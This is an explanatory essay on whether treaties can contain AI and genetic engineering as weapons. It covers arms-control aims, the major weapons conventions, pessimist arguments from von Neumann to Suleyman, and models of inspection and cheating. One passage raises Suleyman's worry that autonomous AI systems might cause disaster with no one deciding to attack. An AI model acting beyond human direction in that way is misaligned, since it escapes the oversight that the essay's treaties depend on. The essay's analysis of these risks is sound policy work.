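# Can international agreements contain the use of AI and genetic engineering as weapons?

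## What it means to contain a weapon

Arms control is agreement between states to limit the weapons they develop, own or use. In the twentieth century it dealt mostly with things an inspector could count, such as warships, missiles and stocks of poison gas. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks such as recognising images, planning or writing computer code, is harder to count. So is genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of an organism's genes. Hospitals, universities and private firms work with both every day, and people can email a program or a gene sequence to another country.

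Pessimists say AI and genetic engineering are too useful, too cheap and too easy to hide for international agreements to contain their use as weapons. Those who disagree point to earlier treaties. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, counts the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons and the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons among the most successful agreements on record, though it acknowledges that all of them have had violators.

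In November 2026, a conference in Geneva discussed autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The delegates agreed to work for two years towards an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

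People who disagree over results like this one often want different things from a treaty. Some want the weapon never to be used. Others want nobody to own it, or would settle for stopping anyone new from acquiring it. An agreement can achieve one of these goals and fail at the others, so whether agreements can contain a weapon depends on which goal is meant.

### The vocabulary

Weaponisation means turning a technology or knowledge into a usable means of attack. Veterinary laboratories keep the bacterium that causes anthrax for research and vaccine work, and those samples are not considered weapons. They become weapons when somebody produces the organism in quantity and adds a way of delivering it to victims. The Biological Weapons Convention makes the same distinction. Article I, reproduced in *Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), covers agents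 of types and in amounts that no peaceful purpose would justify, along with equipment for delivering them in an attack. The same sample can therefore be permitted or prohibited depending on its purpose.

A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. Software that picks out objects in a camera image can steer a tractor around a fence post or a drone into a truck. CNAS describes AI as an enabling technology with countless non-military applications, unlike a landmine or a missile. It concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, though states might still prohibit particular uses.

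In arms control proper, states agree to limits on having, making or using weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, capped the size of warships because its signatories wanted to avoid an expensive building race. Most older agreements concerned only conduct in war. The Catholic Church tried in the twelfth century to stop Christians shooting projectiles at one another, and the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas and expanding bullets. Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the need to restrict even the peacetime spread of a technology has been widely recognized only since the atomic bomb in 1945, with a few forerunners such as the naval treaty. If he is right, states have about eighty years of experience with this task, which they now face again with AI and genetic engineering.

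Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon from reaching new states or groups. For instance, Article III of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* bars members from supplying uranium or plutonium for peaceful use to a state without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can track the material.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. For example, inspectors check that the uranium a state declares for its reactors stays in those reactors. CNAS notes that states sometimes rely on their own intelligence services instead of formal inspections. Judging the evidence is often harder than gathering it. An inspector who finds a large fermenter has learned little about whether a state is making biological weapons, because vaccine makers use fermenters too.

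### What would count as weaponised AI or weaponised biology

AI can contribute to an attack in at least four ways. Autonomous weapon systems are the most discussed. Trager gives three reasons to worry about them: weapons without human operators can multiply into swarms, their behaviour in combat is hard to predict even for their designers, and their victims may be unable to tell who sent them. A second use is the military decision aid, software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets or forecasts an enemy's moves but leaves the order to a person. It belongs here because its output goes straight into decisions to attack, though one could argue that it is not a weapon. Third, AI can carry out cyber attacks by finding and exploiting flaws in other people's computer systems. Finally, it can help someone build a different weapon, by supplying knowledge or doing design work that the builder could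 not manage alone. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover this last use, because the weapon itself is a pathogen or a bomb.

Weaponised genetic engineering primarily means pathogens altered to spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. It also includes pathogens synthesised from a known gene sequence without a natural sample, and toxins, the poisons that living things produce. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane write that an engineered pathogen is more likely than a natural one to cause a global catastrophe, and that nobody knows the upper limit of the damage. This is their judgement, and there has been no such event to measure.

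Other ideas are more speculative. The best known is targeting by genotype, in which an agent would harm only people who carry certain genetic variants. There is no public evidence that anyone has made such an agent. Human populations overlap so much in their genes that an attacker could not count on sparing his own side.

The Biological Weapons Convention applies to biological agents whatever their origin or method of production, so it already forbids engineered or synthesised pathogens as firmly as natural ones. Its members may doubt whether they can detect a violation, but the prohibition itself has no gap. No comparable treaty exists for AI, and the states that met in Geneva have yet to agree on what they would forbid.

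### Four aims

Containment can mean any of four aims, and it is worth keeping them apart.

Containing a weapon can mean four things. The first is no use, which allows states to own the weapon but not to use it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession. The second is no possession, which means that nobody may develop, make or store the weapon. The third is no spread, which lets current holders keep what they have but bars everyone else from acquiring it. The fourth is limited damage if the other three fail, through agreements that stop a weapon from becoming more destructive and through defences such as vaccines, detectors and mine clearance.

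A ban on possessing a weapon also rules out its use, so it is broader than a ban on use alone, which still allows possession. The text of the Biological Weapons Convention does not expressly prohibit the use of biological weapons. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) reports that the convention's members have closed this gap by reasoning that a state cannot use what it does not possess, so use would break the ban on production and stockpiling.

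The aim of eliminating a weapon can also conflict with the aim of stopping its spread. Trager thinks that some powerful states will not give up autonomous weapons or accept the intrusive monitoring that a full ban would need. He therefore suggests authorising a small number of states to develop and even stockpile them, because those states would then have a reason to stop others from joining. Other states would get security guarantees in return for abstaining. Someone who considers the weapon intolerable in any hands would call this result a failure, but someone who mainly fears its spread to fifty countries would not.

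### Four treaties

Four treaties come up throughout the debate.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 191 states have joined it. The treaty bars the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from passing on nuclear weapons, and it bars all other members from acquiring them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear activities of those other members.

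The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. It has no organisation to implement it or inspect its members, only an Implementation Support Unit, which the members decided in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four, according to the unit's 2025 background document for a UN conference on the Middle East.

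The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, forbids the development, production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects weapons sites and industrial plants. It has 193 member states, according to its *About Us* page.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), negotiated in 1980, bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including ones on landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Arms Control Association notes in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* that the convention has no means of verification or enforcement. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons took place under the CCW.

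Set against the four aims, the treaties look like this:

| Treaty | No use | No possession | No spread | Limited damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | No rule | Binds all members except five | Main purpose | Only a duty to negotiate on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| BWC | By implication | Full ban | Bans transfer and assistance | Members must help a state that a violation endangers |
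| CWC | Full ban | Full ban, with destruction of stocks | Bans transfer | Provides for assistance and protection |
| CCW | Bans or restricts use, weapon by weapon | No general rule | Bans transfer of some weapons, such as blinding lasers | Rules on clearing unexploded munitions |

The blinding-laser protocol shows how narrow a working agreement can be. It bans the use and sale of lasers meant to blind people permanently, but members may still develop and store them. CNAS nonetheless judges that the ban has worked remarkably well so far. One reason it gives is that armies lose little, since they may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily.

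### Three cases

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since August 1945. Containment has so far succeeded in preventing their use, but it has plainly failed to prevent states from having them. The NPT is not directly responsible for the success, because it contains no promise by any state not to use the weapons. Whatever has restrained their owners, whether fear of retaliation, moral revulsion or luck, comes mostly from outside the treaty.

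The pattern is different when a state makes a banned weapon in secret. The Soviet Union belonged to the BWC but violated it on a large scale, and for years the other members could not prove it. The treaty failed to prevent possession in that case, but Trager still thinks it has probably reduced the role of biological weapons in world affairs, because hardly any government now claims to have them and scientists cannot openly admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can know with much certainty what states would have built without the treaty.

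Secrecy also produces false alarms. Of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one, according to a study cited in the introduction to the collection by Bertherat and colleagues. Good verification would have helped the wrongly suspected countries and exposed the others. It might also have removed one motive for building such weapons, the belief that a rival already has them.

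The last case is a weapon that any skilled group could build, such as a small commercial drone with an explosive and targeting software from the internet. Preventing possession or spread is not a realistic aim here, because the parts are on general sale and the software can be copied. Trager accepts that it may be impossible to keep simple AI out of drones. He expects large, coordinated swarms to be different, since building that many drones may take the resources of a bigger organisation. Containing this weapon would mostly mean pursuing the fourth aim, keeping it at small scale and defending against what remains, with the first aim left to the police.

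### States, and everyone else

Treaties are contracts between governments, so the drone builder in the last case is not a party to them. Yassif, Korol and Kane argue that states and non-state actors call for opposite strategies. A state has money, laboratories and trained people, so denying it the capability to make a biological weapon is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Other governments can influence its intention by increasing the drawbacks of a programme and reducing the expected benefit. A group with apocalyptic beliefs may not be deterred by drawbacks at all, but it usually lacks staff and funds, and governments can keep materials, equipment and expertise away from it. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attempted several large-scale biological attacks in the 1990s and failed each time.

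In the same collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential is useless to a state for attack or deterrence, because it would spread beyond anyone's control and come back to the state that released it. This gives governments a selfish reason to avoid the worst agents, but gives no such reason to people who want a catastrophe. It is unclear how many such people exist. Yassif, Korol and Kane quote Lawrence Kerr's remark that the world once had 3,000 named apocalyptic groups, but that count doesn't show which of them could run a laboratory.

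The division is blurred because a government can arm or shelter a group, and a group can recruit state-trained scientists. Denial also depends on the weapon staying difficult to make. Yassif and her co-authors themselves warn that advances in biotechnology are making catastrophic misuse possible for a wider range of actors.

International law reaches individuals through national law. Article IV of the BWC obliges each member to take the measures needed to prevent anyone on its territory from making or keeping biological weapons. The CWC is more specific. Article VII, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to back this with criminal penalties. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation* gives legislators a checklist of acts that a statute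 must prohibit, including making, transferring and using chemical weapons. Security Council resolution 1540, of 2004, obliges all states, including those that have joined none of the treaties, to have similar laws against non-state actors for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The CCW is a partial exception, because its rules on the conduct of hostilities also address armed groups that are parties to a conflict.

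A treaty therefore restrains an individual who wants to make a weapon, if it does so at all, through national measures such as licensing, customs checks and prosecution. These measures differ from one country to the next. The BWC's support unit gives this as a reason for more countries to join, saying that wider membership would leave fewer places where bioterrorists can work with impunity.

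## The argument that containment must fail

Licensing, customs checks and prosecution are effective only if a government can tell dangerous work from ordinary work and stop it in time. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on American nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that any government could do so for long. He was thinking of reactors, computers and control of the climate. Later pessimists have applied much the same reasoning to AI and genetic engineering, though they disagree with him, and with one another, about what to do.

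### How the case developed

In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argues that industrial societies absorbed the strain of new technology from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. By the 1950s they were running out of room, because one country could now produce effects anywhere on earth. He concludes that a ban on the most dangerous technologies would fail. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can keep them apart. Officials who tried to separate secret military science from open science succeeded, by his estimate, for perhaps five years. A ban would also reward any country that broke it, since that country would have a weapon its rivals lacked. The ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement, and von Neumann thinks an authority capable of this could exist only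 in a world that had already settled its conflicts. He adds that industrial civilisation is too attached to invention to accept such a restraint before a disaster.

He would have preferred to abolish war, but he noted that the revulsion against war after 1918 had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. The only alternative he saw was patience and a long series of small, correct decisions.

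Von Neumann argues against prohibiting a whole technology and the research behind it, but a treaty can forbid much less than that. The BWC, for example, leaves microbiology legal. He wrote before either that treaty or the NPT existed. His five-year estimate is about how long secrets last, which matters less when the knowledge is already public and only the product is illegal.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shifts the concern from states to individuals. He worries about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms). The makers of twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction needed rare materials, protected information or large facilities. Joy thinks weapons based on the new technologies will require only knowledge, which he calls "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".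 Unlike bombs, the products of these technologies, such as engineered organisms, may also copy themselves. And private companies are developing the technologies for profit, so a government can't stop the work just by closing a weapons laboratory.

Joy proposes "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research because the knowledge is too dangerous, rather than concluding that containment must fail. His precedent is the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He considers verification difficult but possible. It would resemble the checks needed for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale, and would extend to private companies and computer networks, compromising some privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. The precedent is weaker than he makes it sound. It shows that a state may judge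 a weapon not worth having, but not that other states can verify a promise to give one up, and they could not do so in the Soviet case.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, answered him within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argues that these developments are inevitable and that the proper response is ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He and Joy largely agree on where the technology is heading but disagree on whether anyone could decide to stop developing it.

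The British philosopher John Gray thinks nobody could contain such weapons. In *Straw Dogs* (2002), he attacks the belief that humans differ radically from other animals and are destined to rise above natural limits. "Technology is not something that humankind can control," he writes in a passage that the website Farnam Street quotes. He observes that tyrants and pogroms are old, but that the Holocaust needed railways, the telegraph and poison gas. According to a hostile review from the Future Cities Project, he regards the growth of knowledge as inevitable and expects people in conflict over resources to use it for their own shifting ends. He also dismisses calls to limit scientific enquiry, which rules out Joy's remedy.

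Gray makes a fair objection to anyone who writes as if humanity were a single person making choices. The objection is weaker against arms control, because a treaty requires only that particular governments, rather than humanity as a whole, accept a particular limit. The governments that gave up blinding lasers did so without mastering technology in general.

The version closest to the present debate is in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, and Michael Bhaskar. They claim that almost every important technology, from the plough to the telephone, has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread everywhere. They call this a seemingly immutable law. Their evidence has a weakness, because a technology that governments had suppressed early would never have become important enough to be counted.

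They also define containment more broadly than an arms controller would, as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps shut down a technology. All four aims of arms control concern weapons, so a technology can escape containment in Suleyman's sense while the weapons made from it remain limited. For example, every industrial country has a chemical industry, but nearly all have agreed to give up chemical weapons.

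### The argument in five premises

The shared argument can be set out in five steps. Each threatens different aims.

1. Civilian value makes the technology spread. Hospitals and companies pay for it, so many countries acquire skills and equipment that a weapon maker would also need. This threatens the aim of no spread.
2. The weapon needs knowledge more than rare materials. Suppliers then have little to withhold, and a state that destroys its stocks still knows how to replace them. This threatens no spread and no possession.
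3. Military work looks like civilian work. An inspector who can't tell them apart can't confirm that a state has no weapon, or that it has kept to a limit on how destructive the weapon may be. This threatens no possession and part of limited damage.
4. Each state gains by defecting. If its rivals comply, a cheat gets ahead of them, and if they cheat, an honest state is exposed. This threatens no possession, agreed limits on destructiveness, and also no use wherever striking first would pay.
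5. A few defectors are enough for catastrophe. This threatens no use and limited damage, since a single failure could do more harm than any defence could absorb.

No single author makes the whole argument in this form. Von Neumann supplies the premises about usefulness, cheating, and the resemblance between military and civilian work, and he has states in mind throughout. Joy adds the claims about knowledge and small groups, but he hopes that inspectors can tell military and civilian work apart.

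The conclusion that nothing can be contained requires all four aims to fail, and the first three premises fall far short of showing that. Even if AI or genetic engineering spreads widely, a weapon maker needs little besides knowledge, and inspectors are helpless, the many states able to have the weapon might still not use it, just as no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The fourth premise is also weaker for use than for possession. A state may gain from a secret weapon it never uses, but using it invites retaliation or, with a pandemic pathogen, infection at home.

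The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise. Without it, the argument predicts a world of many armed states and groups, which is dangerous but may be survivable. The other premises are also open to evidence. The third and fourth depend on how well rivals can check one another, and the second depends on what a weapon maker must still buy or learn by practice.

### What the number of holders does to the risk

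A short calculation shows why pessimists care so much about small groups. Its probabilities are all invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

If *n* holders each have a chance *p* of using the weapon in any given year, independently of the other holders and of what happens in other years, the chance that none of them uses it in *T* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*nT*</sup>. The chance of at least one use is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nT*</sup>.

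If nine states hold a weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of using it in any year, the chance that none of them uses it in 50 years is 0.999 to the power 450, or about 64%, which leaves a 36% chance that at least one does. If 1,000 groups are capable of using it and each has a 0.01% yearly chance, the chance of at least one use over the same period is about 99%. The risk is higher because there are 111 times as many groups as states, while each group is only ten times less likely to act.

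| Invented case | Yearly chance for each holder | Chance of at least one use in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nine states, independent | 0.1% | 36% |
| Nine states that all use the weapon in the same year or not at all | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 groups, independent | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1,000 groups, with even odds that the weapon is beyond all of them | 0% or 0.02% | 50% |
| 100 groups, independent | 0.001% | 5% |

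The assumption that states act independently is a strong one. States go to war with one another, so a state and its rival are often tempted to use a weapon in the same year. Shared causes like this make a first use less likely but its consequences worse. In the extreme case where all nine states act together or not at all, the chance of any use falls from 36% to 5%, but a failure would involve nine attackers at once.

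For small groups, the largest shared factor may be uncertainty about whether any of them could make the weapon at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them can, and that otherwise each group has a 0.02% chance of attacking in any given year. The average yearly chance per group is still 0.01%, but the chance of an attack within 50 years drops from 99% to 50%. The simple version made an attack nearly certain partly because it assumed that all 1,000 groups were capable.

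The calculation also keeps the number of groups and their yearly chance of using a weapon fixed for 50 years. If governments reduced the capable groups to 100 and the yearly chance to 0.001% for each, the probability of any use over that period would be about 5%, even without a perfect ban. Using a weapon also does not always cause a catastrophe, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures show. If only one attempt in fifty succeeded on a catastrophic scale, the probability of a catastrophe within 50 years from the 1,000 independent groups would be about 10%, which is still alarming but leaves much more room for policy to matter.

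### Bostrom's easily made bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the second and fifth premises to their extreme to work out what safety would then require. His example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

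Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Even if the American government closed every university physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Once a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, but plenty would remain in drawers and rubbish heaps. In the better of the two outcomes Bostrom describes, people abandon the cities and live under constant police searches. In the worse, societies collapse into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

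From this he draws the general hypothesis that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing even the gravest crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

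Most ordinary remedies fail in Bostrom's scenario. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are indifferent to it. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. Ruining civilisation might take one attacker or many thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent that only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

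States would therefore have to watch everybody closely enough to stop an attack while somebody was preparing it. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. One country could ruin the scheme by refusing to take part, so he adds a global authority that could compel it to join. The system might also have to exist before the weapon did, because it would take years to build and instructions for making the weapon can spread online in a day.

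Bostrom describes what stability would require but withholds judgement on whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He also lists narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as background checks on staff at certain laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers no longer buy their own synthesis machines. Where possible, he would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

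*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Bostrom's argument that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not a given. Bostrom's answer to the first objection is that a few people are enough. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause a catastrophe and impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. That is a guess, and most of the 8,000 would not know how to engineer a virus. Bostrom's example of a weapon made with glass and a battery assumes that everyone is able to build it. Bostrom himself gives more support to the second objection, since he wants researchers to avoid particular projects, such as developing cheaper methods of enriching uranium.

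In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, which is the trend that makes the thought experiment seem urgent. He also complains that Bostrom searches for overlooked benefits of stronger government without searching equally hard for overlooked harms.

The thought experiment shows that if a weapon were that easy to make and that destructive, agreements between governments would not contain it unless those governments could also control what individuals did in private. It offers no evidence that any existing weapon is both that easy to make and that destructive, and the bomb itself was not.

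### Suleyman's case for trying anyway

Suleyman believes that AI and synthetic biology (designing new organisms and redesigning existing ones) are much harder to contain than earlier technologies. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs explain his four reasons in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), their review of his book.

Asymmetry means that disrupting the world order, which used to take an army or a large industrial base, may soon take only a small laboratory or a laptop. Hyper-evolution means that the technology improves through fast cycles of learning, so a rule written for one version may soon have to apply to a very different one. Omni-use is a stronger form of dual use, in which the same system can serve chemistry, medicine, commerce and war. Autonomy means that AI systems act with less and less human direction, and may come to run their own research and development.

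Asymmetry is the same as the premise that a few defectors are enough. Omni-use covers both the spread of the technology and the resemblance between military and civilian work. Autonomy goes beyond the five premises. A system acting on its own might cause a disaster without any government or group having decided to attack, and a treaty that only forbids hostile acts would not cover that case.

Mitcham and Fuchs quote Suleyman's contrast between these general technologies and a "constrained, single-task technology, stuck in a tiny niche". Nuclear weapons, which he treats as a partial exception to his law of spread, are much closer to the single-task kind. Warheads have no civilian buyers, their explosive material is difficult to produce, and nobody can copy them electronically. The exception is only partial because nine states have nuclear weapons and, by Bostrom's figures, the world had 70,000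 warheads at the peak of the Cold War.

Suleyman still favours attempting containment, because he thinks doing without the technologies would be dangerous too. He hopes that AI will help societies cope with climate change, ageing populations and the supply of food, and he thinks people would be exposed without it. Suleyman and Bhaskar call this the dilemma: catastrophe could follow from either the new technologies or their absence. They look for a "narrow path" between openness and closure. The dilemma is a reason to attempt containment, but it is not evidence that the attempt will succeed.

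Suleyman proposes ten steps. He wants a research effort on AI safety and biosafety comparable to the Apollo programme, audits to check that safety measures work, and slower development, perhaps through export controls. He wants critics to help build the technology instead of only writing about it, and companies to pursue a public purpose alongside profit. He thinks governments should build systems and set standards themselves, and negotiate international agreements modelled on the nuclear treaty. He also calls for a culture among scientists and engineers that supports containment, and for popular movements that demand it. The tenth step is to make the other nine fit together.

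Mitcham and Fuchs find Suleyman's chapters on why containment is impossible more convincing than his remedies, many of which they call naive and unrealistic. They think an international safety programme would be a "wicked" problem, more like ending poverty than like Apollo, which was a hard engineering problem. They doubt that any nation or international body could detect and stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They also wonder whether Suleyman suffers from the "pessimism aversion" he diagnoses in others, the habit of playing down conclusions that seem too gloomy.

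They do not accuse Suleyman of exaggerating the danger, though they expect historians of technology to find his picture of successive waves simplistic. Hanson's scepticism gives more support to the charge of exaggeration. He was writing about Bostrom and similar warnings from the technology industry, but his doubt applies equally to Suleyman's claim about asymmetry, that small groups are gaining the power to kill millions. If that claim is wrong, Suleyman has overstated the most frightening part of his case.

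The fact that no such attack has happened does little to settle this. In the invented example of 1,000 independent groups, an attack within 50 years was almost certain, yet any given decade had a 37% chance of passing without one. A decade without an attack is therefore weak evidence against Suleyman, though it doesn't support him either. Someone who predicts catastrophe from small groups should be able to say what those groups can do now that they couldn't do ten years ago.

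The criticism of his remedies is fair if containment means supervising an entire technology worldwide, but it is less damaging if the aims are narrower. One country can delay the spread of a weapon with export controls, and a single company can audit its own systems. Mitcham and Fuchs acknowledge that steps by the European Parliament and the US Congress to regulate AI can be read as attempts to carry out his proposals on government involvement and international agreements.

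Suleyman also concedes something close to Gray's objection. He observes that writers on technology keep saying what "we" should do when no "we" exists that could do it. His answer is to build one, but he is vague about how. Some limits would need far less cooperation. If a weapon depends on a machine or material that only a few suppliers make, those suppliers' governments could slow its spread without the rest of the world's consent.

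## When rival states can agree to limits and check them

A few suppliers can slow a weapon's spread on their own, but limiting what the leading military powers own requires those powers to agree, and each will want proof that the others are complying. Pessimists expect agreement to break down at this point because every state gains by cheating. But a state that means to comply could let its rivals inspect it, and it is not obvious why so few do.

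### Why a state might refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why rival states seldom agree to limit arms, when they could in principle negotiate the outcome an arms race would have produced and save the money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because weapons programmes are not inherently hard to observe. A state can admit as many inspectors as it takes to satisfy the other side.

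Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors learn more than they came to check. Someone who inspects a military base for banned missiles also learns how its guards work and what condition its other weapons are in. A workable deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to catch a cheat (what they call the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use its new knowledge to attack or to arm more effectively (the security requirement). If each increase in transparency greatly reduces security, no amount of monitoring meets both requirements.

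They put this into a bargaining model in which one state might arm in secret and the other tries to stop it, by offering better terms or by resorting to war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state has no reason to arm in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs *k* and has a probability λ of producing the weapon in one period. If it succeeds, the cheating state gets *W*, its expected payoff from a conflict once newly armed, instead of *V*, its payoff if the deal collapses. The left side is what the state risks losing. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms spending and conflict. The state loses its share of *S* if the effort succeeds, since the new weapon becomes known, or if the effort fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

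Spies and satellites alone provide some level of τ. If that is enough, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which inspection raises τ but may also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war. If inspection only raised τ, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the states could make inspection closer. In the main version of the model, only one side can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

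### A worked bargain

An invented example illustrates the two requirements. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of two states, undetected cheating is worth 40, and detected cheating is worth 0, the same as having no agreement. Inspection exposes secrets, which subtracts *c* from each state's total whether or not it cheats.

If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and inspection costs *c*, cheating is worth 40(1 − *q*) − *c* on average and honesty is worth 10 − *c*. The cost of inspection is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when 10 ≥ 40(1 − *q*), so the chance of detection must be at least 75%. Joining the agreement is worthwhile only if *c* is below 10.

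But *c* usually rises with *q*, because inspectors have to see more to catch more violations. Suppose first that states build the weapon in a few dedicated plants, so that *c* = 8*q*. At 75% detection, *c* is 6, which leaves each state 4 better off than without an agreement. Even at certain detection, *c* would be only 8.

Now suppose the weapon's parts are spread among ordinary bases and factories, so that *c* = 16*q*. A 75% chance of detection then has a cost of 12, which is more than the 10 that restraint is worth. To keep the cost below 10, the states would have to accept less than a 62.5% chance of detection, and at that level a state gains by cheating.

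| Chance of detection | Cheating, before the cost of inspection (honesty is worth 10) | Net value of an honest agreement, dedicated plants | Net value of an honest agreement, shared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 62.5% | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | −6 |

Any level of inspection from 75% upwards works for dedicated plants, but no level works for shared sites, even though both states would gain from restraint and neither is especially ill-intentioned. The example is cruder than Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the secrets one side loses give the other a military advantage and the two can compensate each other with better terms.

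The numbers also depend on how the two states compare. If one is behind, an agreement would keep it there, so it might value restraint at only 4. Deterring it from cheating would then take a 90% chance of detection, and it would join only if it lost less than 4 from inspection. Even for the weapon made in dedicated plants, 90% detection means a loss of 7.2, so the state would not join. This is one reason to expect agreements between states that are roughly equal.

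A cautious state will demand more inspection when it is unsure how much its rival values undetected cheating. If it can't tell whether that value is 10 or 70, it needs a detection chance of about 86% to be safe in the worse case. A new technology with unclear military uses creates this uncertainty. Political uncertainty may work differently. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

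Agreement is harder to reach when a state hopes for a decisive lead. If undetected cheating were worth 200, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise to 95%, which is demanding but conceivable. But a state that expects to win an open race may also value having no agreement at 15, and then it won't sign for a benefit of 10 even if inspection does it no harm. Coe and Vaynman could answer that its rival should offer it better terms, since negotiating a lead takes fewer resources than racing for one. This works if both sides agree on who would win, but if each expects to win, they want 30 between them and restraint yields only 20. Their model leaves this case out because it assumes that both states know everything relevant except whether one of them is secretly arming.

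A state can also seek an advantage over its rival through the agreement itself. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three purposes of negotiation. He finds that governments usually pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A state that wants an advantage may therefore negotiate, but it will propose limits on whatever its rival does best.

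### What governments feared inspectors would see

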